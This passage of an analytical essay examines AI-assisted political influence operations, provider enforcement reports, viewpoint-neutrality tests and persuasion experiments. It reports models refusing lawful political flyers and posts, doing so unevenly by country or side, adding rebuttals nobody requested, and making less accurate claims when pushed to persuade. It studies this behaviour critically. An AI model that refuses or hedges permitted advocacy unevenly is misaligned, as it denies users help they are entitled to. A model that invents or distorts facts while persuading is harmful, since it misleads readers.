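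A third user's case is harder to classify. This person worked for a state-owned broadcaster and had Claude write tickers, screen captions, voiceover scripts and headlines from material published by Russian newswires, the foreign intelligence service and the Defence Ministry. Anthropic does not identify an invented claim or a false persona here. The work was propaganda, but viewers could find out whose channel they were watching. Anthropic notes that the users tried to conceal their identities, though this mainly hid them from the provider rather than the audience.

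If Anthropic banned this person for working for the Kremlin's media, it was excluding a particular actor, much as Twitter did when it stopped taking advertisements from state-controlled outlets. There are respectable reasons for such a rule, and Anthropic calls the outlets "sanctioned". But the rule has nothing to do with disclosure, and a provider that wants one should state it openly. Otherwise the provider will struggle to explain why a caption writer at another state-funded broadcaster may use the same model for the same task.

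In another case, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station called Lengo Songo. The station's contracts, scripts and posts made it look like a local enterprise, but the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded it in 2017. Sputnik and Lengo Songo both carried the Kremlin's message, but only Lengo Songo's listeners had reason to think it came from their own country. Claude refused the operator's most aggressive request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

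### Sorting the cases

The table below compares eight of the cases. "False content" means false claims about the subject under discussion, so a made-up author counts as a fake persona instead. "Not shown" means the provider's report does not establish the point.

| Case | False content | Hidden sponsor | Fake persona | Consistent viewpoint | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French agency | Some | Yes | Yes | No | Two |
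| Kenyan tweets | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Yes, in the political posts | One |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Three |
| UAE-linked campaign | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three |
| Russian state media | Some | In part | In part | Yes | Not rated |
| International Burke Institute | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low Three |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Not on price rises | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate rating |
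| "No Bell" | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low Four |

Fake personas identify the cases best, appearing in six of the eight and in part of a seventh. Hidden sponsors appear clearly in five and partly in one, and false content appears in only three. Fake personas probably outnumber hidden sponsors because investigators can prove them more easily. In the Kenya case, Anthropic could read the instruction to imitate ordinary people, but it could not see who, if anyone, had ordered the tweets.

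The Bangladeshi case is the main exception. A rule about who is speaking would barely have applied to it, so a provider needs a separate rule against fabrication.

Seven of the eight show a consistent viewpoint, but this doesn't set them apart from honest advocacy, which has one too. In two other cases in its report, Anthropic banned users on opposite sides over Iran for much the same conduct. In one, users working for or on behalf of Iranian propaganda institutions disguised state messages as independent voices and attributed false claims to Western research institutes. In the other, people linked to an exiled opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to his contacts in his name.

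The comparison has two weaknesses. Both companies define influence operations largely by concealment, so it is unsurprising that the operations they report involve it. The table also includes no honest campaigns, so it can show how many operations each criterion catches but not how many legitimate advocates it would stop.

### How far the operations spread

The last column uses the Breakout Scale, whose lowest category is for content that stays on one platform. As the two companies apply the scale, Category Two covers activity on several platforms that gets little genuine attention. Category Three operations show some signs of reaching real communities on several platforms, and Category Four operations have got their material into mainstream media. None of the rated cases in the table went above Category Four.

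Most of the operations had few readers. Anthropic put one of its nine cases in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and only the Central African radio station in Category Four. It left the Russian state-media case unrated. The Kenyan tweets spread only among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. The Burke Institute's posts typically drew few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

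AI text alone does not bring an audience, and a case in OpenAI's February report suggests why. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but because they all came from the same batch, account size explains the difference better than writing quality does.

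An operation with low reach still merits attention, because a provider may catch it before the operator has built an audience. Low reach does suggest that distribution is the main constraint. The widest genuine audiences in Anthropic's cases came through state media, which already had radio frequencies and television channels.

The ratings are also less precise than they look. No Bell reached the low end of Category Four because news sites printed its articles, even though its most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. The Rybar operation stayed in Category Three despite the tweet with 150,000 views. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because matching material appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that the material reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted it. It put the Malaysian platform in Category Two, although that operation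 was also active in several places without spreading beyond them.

### Reports from Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google publishes often but gives few details. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists removals from YouTube and its other services, mostly in two-sentence entries that give the number of channels, the language and the side they took. In April, for example, Google closed 13 channels linked to Argentina that supported a candidate in Colombia's presidential election, and 110 linked to Chile that attacked one candidate and supported another. In May it closed 157 channels linked to the United States that backed one American party against another, but the bulletin does not name either party. One group of 21 Korean-language channels both supported and criticised the South Korean government.

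The bulletin is good evidence that Google acts against operations on many sides, but it rarely explains what was deceptive about them. It describes the channels as "coordinated", usually without stating whether their claims were false, who paid for them or whom they pretended to be. The entries also concern what people posted on Google's platforms, not what they asked Gemini to write.

Google reports on Gemini separately. The May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* from Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) found that influence operators used AI for research, drafting, translation and some coding. Google had not found the resulting content in circulation, and concluded that these uses had given campaigns no "breakthrough capabilities". A newer Google report, from September, describes influence operators, spies and criminals generally moving from basic prompting to more autonomous work with AI, according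 to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

Comparable 2026 case reports on Meta's or Microsoft's AI products are hard to find. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), which compares what AI companies disclose, credits Meta with quarterly reports that include influence operations. Those reports are about its social media platforms, however. Meta also shares leads with other companies, and one of its leads started OpenAI's investigation of No Bell.

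### What outsiders can check

The providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Readers therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how common influence operations are or what share of them relies on fake personas.

The cases probably also over-represent careless operators. The Bangladeshi user put "fake news" in the program's name. The Iranian users hid their location but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. A secretly paid professor who asks for one well-sourced op-ed would leave no clues like these. None of the cases in the table centres on such an op-ed, but that is very weak evidence of how often people write them.

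Outsiders can look up the websites and posts that a report identifies, but they can't read the user's conversations with the AI assistant, which often contain the best evidence of what the user intended. Social media companies have sometimes shared more. Twitter used to release sets of posts from fake state-linked accounts, and Meta has an archive of removed material for researchers. AI providers have a harder privacy problem because the conversations are private, unlike public posts, but they could let a few independent researchers examine them under confidentiality rules.

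Outside researchers have corrected one of OpenAI's findings. In 2024 OpenAI gave a Russian operation called "Stop News" a Category Three rating, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with several websites in Britain. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI accepted this in an October 2025 report and lowered the rating to Category Two. In the same report, OpenAI also credited the Philippine news site Philstar with independently finding part of a Chinese network that had stayed active on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

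Some problems in the reports are visible without outside evidence. Anthropic's summary of trends mentions ghostwritten testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The only case with such testimony is the UAE-linked campaign, and in that case study Anthropic says it cannot confirm that any of it reached its intended audience. The case study is probably more reliable than the summary. In the Malaysian case, view counts in the millions came from the operator's own dashboards, and Anthropic warns that it could not verify them.

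*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect loss of control over AI, recommends treating AI companies' safety disclosures like any interested party's reports about itself, and considering them preliminary until technical evidence from outside the company supports them. The same caution seems right for enforcement reports, although providers often admit what they could not establish, which makes their reports more believable than ordinary publicity.

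A provider also cannot see what people do with other models. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called OpenAI's reports a "brief window" and predicted that within a year malicious actors would be running models on their own machines. Part of this has come true. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. Weeks later the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also described colleagues working with locally run Chinese models. But providers have kept some visibility for longer than Schneier expected. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon, which criticised American AI, were still using an American company's model.

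### OpenAI's interest in data centres

Another difficulty with that case is that OpenAI depends on data centres and gains if the public distrusts people who oppose them. OpenAI's June report calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". It also covers a second Chinese cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", which OpenAI connected to X accounts. Those accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, so OpenAI was investigating attacks on its own reputation as well as its industry.

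The timing of OpenAI's report added to the suspicion. Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported that industry groups were blaming China and its allies for online hostility to data centres. Critics replied that the industry was using China as a bogeyman to distract from real local opposition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI's findings echoed the industry groups' rhetoric. BGR's *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers* argued that the report played down genuine concerns about energy, and advised readers to consider it alongside other evidence.

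Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations and devised the Breakout Scale, told reporters that the debate over data centers "existed already" and that the company saw no signs the China-linked operation to influence it had succeeded. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that an OpenAI official said this seemed to be the first China-linked operation on the subject that the company had seen using its models.

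Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions about the size of the problem. Darren Linvill, who co-leads a centre at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, said "we haven't found much" in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but saw little need for them when so many real people already objected to data centres. A Gallup poll cited in the article found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities.

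The social media analytics company Graphika had followed the debate over data centres on several platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek said in WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that Americans were leading the online opposition. She described a lack of organised foreign activity, with two exceptions: a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally brought up US technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money.

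OpenAI's narrow finding therefore looks sound. It reported a small covert operation, and researchers who looked for a large one did not find it. The finding does not support broader claims that China is funding the opposition, because a hidden sponsor behind some accounts does not show that everyone making the same argument has one. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, had already accused a local non-profit, Alliance for a Better Utah, of working for the Chinese government. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with its revenue over the previous decade.

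OpenAI could do more to show that its commercial interests do not affect which operations it exposes. If it finds a network of fake residents who support data centres, reporting it in the same detail as other operations would be the most convincing step.

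## Can the line be drawn by viewpoint?

Refusing requests because of the side they take would be a poor way for a provider to stop influence operations, although it is defensible for a few causes. Such a rule would be easy to apply, because the side is usually obvious from the request, unlike a hidden sponsor.

### Extremism and other harmful causes

The best argument for a viewpoint rule is that the other criteria allow some harmful texts. Suppose a man wants a leaflet arguing that a religious minority should lose the right to vote. He will sign it and pay for the printing himself, and it makes no checkable factual claims. Rules on sponsors, fake personas and falsehood would all allow the leaflet, yet it would do serious harm if it persuaded people. A speechwriter can turn down such a client without censoring him, and it seems odd to hold a company that sells access to a model to a stricter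 standard.

Most providers accept some of this argument. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, compared eight AI companies and found that all except xAI had a policy on hate speech. The Anthropic rules they quoted prohibited promoting violent extremism, depicting support for organisations associated with it, and promoting discrimination based on traits such as race or religion.

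Most of a ban on extremist propaganda concerns incitement, even though it looks like a viewpoint rule. A campaigner for a region's independence might ask for an article demanding a referendum, or for one urging readers to attack police stations. Both articles support independence, so a provider that refuses only the second is not objecting to that view. It should also refuse an opponent of independence who asks for an article urging attacks on the campaigners.

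Models seem to refuse requests involving political violence at about the same rate whether or not the target country tolerates criticism of its leaders. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to justify violence against governments and leaders, and to write limericks depicting or endorsing it. The models refused 94% of these requests for countries that tolerate such criticism and 92% for countries that punish it.

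Some of the bans do depend on viewpoint. The leaflet on voting rights calls for a new law, not an attack, but a ban on promoting discrimination would still cover it. The harm to the minority can justify that exception if the provider states it narrowly, but few do. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that only Mistral specified which groups its hate speech policy protected. People also disagree about what counts as discrimination. Supporters and opponents of racial preferences in university admissions accuse each other of it.

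### Why a broader rule fails

A provider that refused to help anyone oppose the electricity price cap would turn away the utility with its signed op-ed and an unpaid economist who sincerely expects a cap to cause shortages. It would still help someone invent fifty residents who support the cap. Under that rule, the French agency that argued whichever side its customer wanted would have lost its orders for one side and kept the rest.

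The rule would also make the provider a political censor. If one newspaper rejects an article, the writer can try another, but only a few companies make the leading models, and many other products run on them. The Oversight Board warns that a restriction in an underlying model can suppress a whole category of expression in every product built on that model, often without users knowing.

Users' ability to switch providers counts in the rule's favor only while providers disagree about which views to refuse. If providers share the same assumptions, or a government presses them all in the same direction, switching won't help.

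### Uneven refusals, help and investigations

A provider can promise neutrality and still favour one side in practice. The Oversight Board's study gives the clearest recent evidence. In March 2026 its researchers asked each model they tested for protest flyers and satirical limericks criticising leaders and institutions in ten places. Five enforce laws against such criticism: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five are Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

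Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive countries and 16% of the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the first group and none of the second, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. The Board's text and one of its tables give different figures for several of the other models, so the figures for those models are less reliable.

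Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer all five times when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles, but refused all five times for Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman and the King of Thailand. When it refused a flyer about Turkey's president, it cited a rule against targeting "any political figure, regardless of country", but it did not apply that rule to Trump.

The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where no law forbids criticism of the Thai king. They could not determine whether the pattern came from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. Local law is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places.

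The researchers never asked the models for flyers praising the same leaders, so the results can't show whether the models avoid only criticism of Xi or all campaign material about him. Either would frustrate an honest Chinese dissident, but only avoiding criticism alone would favour one side.

Refusals are also the easiest form of bias to notice. The Future of Free Speech reports that outright refusals have become rare, but it also found modest evidence of what it calls soft moderation, in which a model responds with arguments against the position it was asked to support. The user then gets a less useful answer than someone arguing the other side would get.

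A provider can also show bias in what it investigates, by applying the same rule to every case it opens but opening far more cases against one side. OpenAI names the teams that look for covert influence operations, but its election statement gives no criteria for choosing which leads to pursue. An imbalance in published cases would not prove bias, since one side may run more operations. To let outsiders judge, a provider could publish how many investigations it opened into each side of major disputes, including those that found nothing.

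### What governments demand

Governments have begun to set their own rules about the opinions in AI output. In the United States, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July, requires federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into them "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

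Under that exception, an op-ed that takes a side at the user's request doesn't break the rule. Developers can also comply by disclosing the judgments they build in, for example by publishing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

The order is less neutral than the principle it states. It forbids manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and it counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. It gives no example of a conservative dogma. A developer that trained a model to avoid those concepts would be taking a side in an ongoing political dispute.

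Later documents have softened the wording. The White House budget director's December memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It told agencies to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies may ask vendors for bias test results, including those from pairs of political prompts, and for information about any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

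The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, went further in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the agency dropped its proposed ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to ensure the model answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that formal rulemaking has yet to follow.

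The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department issued contract templates for both principles on 20 October and reminded its buyers that compliance was mandatory. Vendors to the two agencies therefore face somewhat different wording for the same policy.

China's rules for AI services offered to the public favour particular political content. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. It also bars developers from collecting training data from any source where more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". A draft companion standard,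 translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET, lists violations of "Socialist Core Values", the Communist Party's official set of values, first among its risks. The main standard both requires and limits refusals, since services must answer every question that is not obviously extreme or designed to elicit illegal content.

China has since added rules for humanlike AI, such as chatbots that play characters. Scientific American reported that a draft would have required these systems to espouse "core socialist values". The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that one enforcement campaign removed more than 5.6 million items and took action against 49,000 accounts. The campaign covered false information, impersonation and vulgar content, so the totals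 do not show how much of the material was political.

### How a paired-prompt test works

Testers can check for viewpoint neutrality by making the same request for each side and comparing the replies. In a hypothetical test, a tester asks a model 20 times for a 400-word op-ed supporting an electricity price cap and 20 times for one opposing it.

| Result | Supporting the cap | Opposing the cap |
|---|---|---|
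| Requests | 20 | 20 |
| Refusals | 1 (5%) | 5 (25%) |
| Op-eds written | 19 | 15 |
| Average length | 400 words | 300 words |
| Op-eds that add a rebuttal nobody requested | 2 | 9 |
| Requests that produced an op-ed without a rebuttal | 17 (85%) | 6 (30%) |

The gap in refusals is weak evidence of unequal treatment, though it looks large. If the model treated both sides alike, six refusals would still split at least this unevenly about 18% of the time. The last row is much stronger evidence, because a gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. Opponents of the cap also get shorter articles. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed most of the difference.

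A test on one topic can't establish that a model is politically biased. The model may have been trained on more articles in favour of price caps, or it may be bad at energy economics. Testers need to try many topics to see whether the same political side keeps getting the weaker replies.

They also need to report refusals separately from balance, because a model that refused to write any op-ed for either side would be perfectly neutral but useless to an advocate. Anthropic's 2024 ban on political advocacy had much the same effect.

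### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version of this test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts include requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

- even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence for both sides
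- how often replies acknowledged opposing views
- how often the model refused.

Scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused only 9% of requests, too few to explain its whole shortfall, so much of it must have come from uneven help with the requests it answered.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic runs these evaluations before each model launch, and one model's score doesn't guarantee that the next will do as well. A single percentage also doesn't show which side got the weaker reply when the two replies in a pair were uneven.

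Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish good results. Fortune (2025) noted that the November test appeared as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". The comparison between companies is also imperfect. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, which asks for political balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Still, Anthropic released the test prompts and grading instructions, so a competitor can repeat the test.

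Models can be at least as consistent as people when grading replies for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but failed to carry out the request, which is as bad as a refusal for someone who needs an op-ed.

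Anthropic's measure of opposing views treats counterarguments as a sign of balance. They usually are in an answer to a policy question, but someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want them. For persuasive writing, the fair comparison is whether essays on both sides get the same number of caveats.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 (lower is better) for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing the model's own politics, covering one side unevenly, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5 had about 30% less bias than its earlier models. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, partly because few users ask slanted political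 questions.

Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. The evaluation is less informative about op-eds because most of its sample prompts are questions and it does not count one-sided coverage as a fault when the user asks for it.

### Independent tests

The Future of Free Speech has tested chatbots since 2024. Its first report, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, found that chatbots refused more than 40% of prompts and were often willing to argue one side of an issue but not the other. By 2025 the refusal rate had fallen to about 25%, according to the free-speech group FIRE.

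In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight newer models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Of these, 24 were requests for the arguments for a position and 40 were requests for a Facebook post promoting one. The table shows the share each model accepted.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
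| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 75% | 40% | 53% |

Most models were more willing to explain a position than to write a post promoting it. Anthropic's model refused 42% of the requests for posts, down from 100% for its predecessor in February 2024. These rates are far above the 3% to 5% that Anthropic found for slightly newer Claude models in November, probably because many of Anthropic's prompts asked for analysis or stories. A provider's overall refusal rate can therefore be a poor guide to how it treats campaign writing.

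Only the two Chinese models refused to explain an argument. All their refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, Taiwan and the treatment of Uyghurs.

These totals measure openness better than neutrality, because they don't show which side the refused posts were on. Llama 4, for example, accepted 95% of these prompts but came last in Anthropic's test of even-handedness. The researchers also submitted each prompt only once and counted a reply with unrequested counterarguments as an acceptance, so the test would miss most soft moderation. Anthropic is now working with The Future of Free Speech and two other organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

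### Pairs that do not match

All these tests depend on somebody deciding that two requests are equivalent. "Support the price cap" and "oppose the price cap" are close to equivalent, but few political disputes produce such closely matched requests. One of Anthropic's pairs, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. If one party has published a detailed plan and the other has not, an accurate model will have more to write about the first party's policies.

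The tone of the prompts can also skew the results. One of OpenAI's strongly liberal questions refers to "racist border militarization" and dying children, while its conservative counterpart describes the country as "being invaded". Nobody can measure whether these are equally inflammatory. If OpenAI's liberal prompts were harsher, that alone could explain why they had more effect on its models. Asking liberals and conservatives to write and rate the prompts together would help, though they might not agree.

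A harder problem arises when the evidence favours one side. Suppose nine of the ten best studies find that price caps lead to more power cuts. An honest op-ed against the cap can cite nine studies, while an honest one in favour can cite only one. Anthropic's grader checks for similar strength of evidence, so it could mark the pair as uneven. A model could then raise its score by exaggerating the weaker case. The US order leaves the same conflict unresolved, because it requires both truthfulness and neutrality but sets no priority between them.

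The better standard is equal effort. A model should write for the cap as readily as against it, search as carefully for evidence on both sides, and add no more caveats to one article than it would to the other. One article may still turn out stronger, and that is acceptable. The model should also be equally strict about facts, and not invent a rise in power cuts for the utility or a fall in them for the cap's supporters.

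## Can the line be drawn by truthfulness?

Truthfulness can't be the main test for influence operations, because many of them use true material. The test is also hard to apply to ordinary advocacy, since an op-ed can mislead readers without containing a false sentence. A provider can still reasonably forbid customers from making up evidence.

### Falsehoods, half-truths and forecasts

Suppose the utility's op-ed against the electricity price cap includes these sentences:

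| Kind | Sentence in the op-ed | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Power cuts doubled in the neighbouring region after its cap came in." | They rose by 20%. |
| True but misleading statement | "Power cuts rose by 20% in the neighbouring region after its cap came in." | Storms caused the rise, and regions without a cap had the same one. |
| Omission | "The neighbouring region has tried a cap, and its power cuts rose." | A second region tried one and had fewer power cuts, but the op-ed never mentions it. |
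| Opinion | "Capping prices is unfair to the company that built the lines." | No record can settle what is fair. |
| Forecast | "If the cap passes, power cuts will become more common within five years." | Nobody knows yet. |

Anyone with the outage records can disprove the claimed doubling in a few minutes. The 20% figure would pass the same check because it is accurate, but readers will draw a false conclusion from it. To find the omission, a checker has to know what else the writer could have included and decide whether it was important enough to mention.

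A forecast can be dishonest before anyone knows whether it is false. If the utility's own engineers have advised that a cap would make no difference to power cuts, the utility is lying about what it expects, even if power cuts happen to increase later. But an outsider would need to see the engineers' advice to prove the lie.

### Writing one side on request

A model that writes this op-ed on request is not lying, because it is making what Anthropic calls a performative assertion. Anthropic sets a much stricter standard for what Claude says in its own voice, ruling out false impressions created through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication, all of which are common in op-eds. If the utility's manager asked Claude whether price caps cause power cuts, an answer that mentioned only the neighbouring region would break that standard, although the same sentence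 in a requested op-ed would not.

But the exemption should not cover everything in the essay. A manager who asks for a persuasive article still expects the figures in it to be real. If Claude invents the doubling unprompted and the manager prints it in good faith, Claude has misled the manager as well as the readers.

If the manager asks for an invented figure, everyone in the conversation knows it is invented, and the objection is that it harms readers. Anthropic does not want Claude to write deceptive essays or help people who want to deceive others, though it generally considers harm that Claude causes directly worse than harm that a user causes with Claude's help.

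OpenAI reaches a similar position in a different way. Its October 2025 Model Spec tells the model not to mislead users, developers or third parties, and counts deliberately withholding important information as a lie of omission. Alone, this rule would prohibit an op-ed that leaves out the second region, since newspaper readers are third parties. But OpenAI lets users override the rule with an explicit instruction, and also tells the model to argue for almost any position on request. Its examples include an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys and a critique of OpenAI.

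In another example, a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies them. OpenAI explains that this isn't lying because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". That explanation considers only the user. It works for satire, whose readers don't expect real statistics either, but readers of the utility's op-ed do expect them. OpenAI leaves most such cases to its usage policies. It wants the model to follow a developer's instructions "without trying to police the truth", and warns that using the output to mislead others may violate those policies.

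### The harm to readers

The best argument for a truthfulness rule is that a falsehood harms readers whoever the sponsor is. A voter who opposes the price cap because of the invented doubling has based the decision on bad evidence, even if the utility signed the article. The signature lets readers allow for bias, but it doesn't help them spot a made-up number that looks like a real one.

A truthfulness rule would also cover cases with no known sponsor, such as the false news stories from Bangladesh.

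### Persuasion and accuracy in experiments

Two large studies in 2025 measured how far conversations with AI change people's political views, and both checked the models' facts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports a study of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

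On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people about three points, or 41%, more than a single 200-word message from the same model, so the message alone must have moved them about seven points. The figure for the message is more relevant to an op-ed, since readers of an op-ed can't have a conversation with it. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

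The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. This instruction was 27% more effective than telling them to be as persuasive as possible, and it also beat storytelling and appeals to moral values. But it made some models much less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Across all the conversations, the researchers' automated checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate.

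Other changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing each reply from an open model with a second model trained to predict persuasion | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training open models on the most persuasive earlier conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |
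| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information | No clear change | −2.5 points |

Telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the false claims were mostly a by-product of making many claims. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España stressed that neither of the two 2025 studies claims that inaccurate information persuades better. Training on successful conversations made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so accuracy and persuasion don't always conflict.

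The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), reports experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. For the three elections, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a model that supported her. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points. These effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

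Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in their commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates.

A truthfulness rule could therefore favour one side in practice. A provider that refused to deliver any op-ed in which it found an error might block more right-leaning articles than left-leaning ones, even when the users had asked for nothing false and the model had introduced the errors. Correcting the errors would be fairer to those users than refusing their requests.

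Conditions in both studies were unusually favourable to persuasion. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign. Without payment, few voters may want to spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot.

In a 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders, analysing 18,978 conversations in four experiments. On political issues, the models beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human message lengths and writing speeds, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised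 against the AI.

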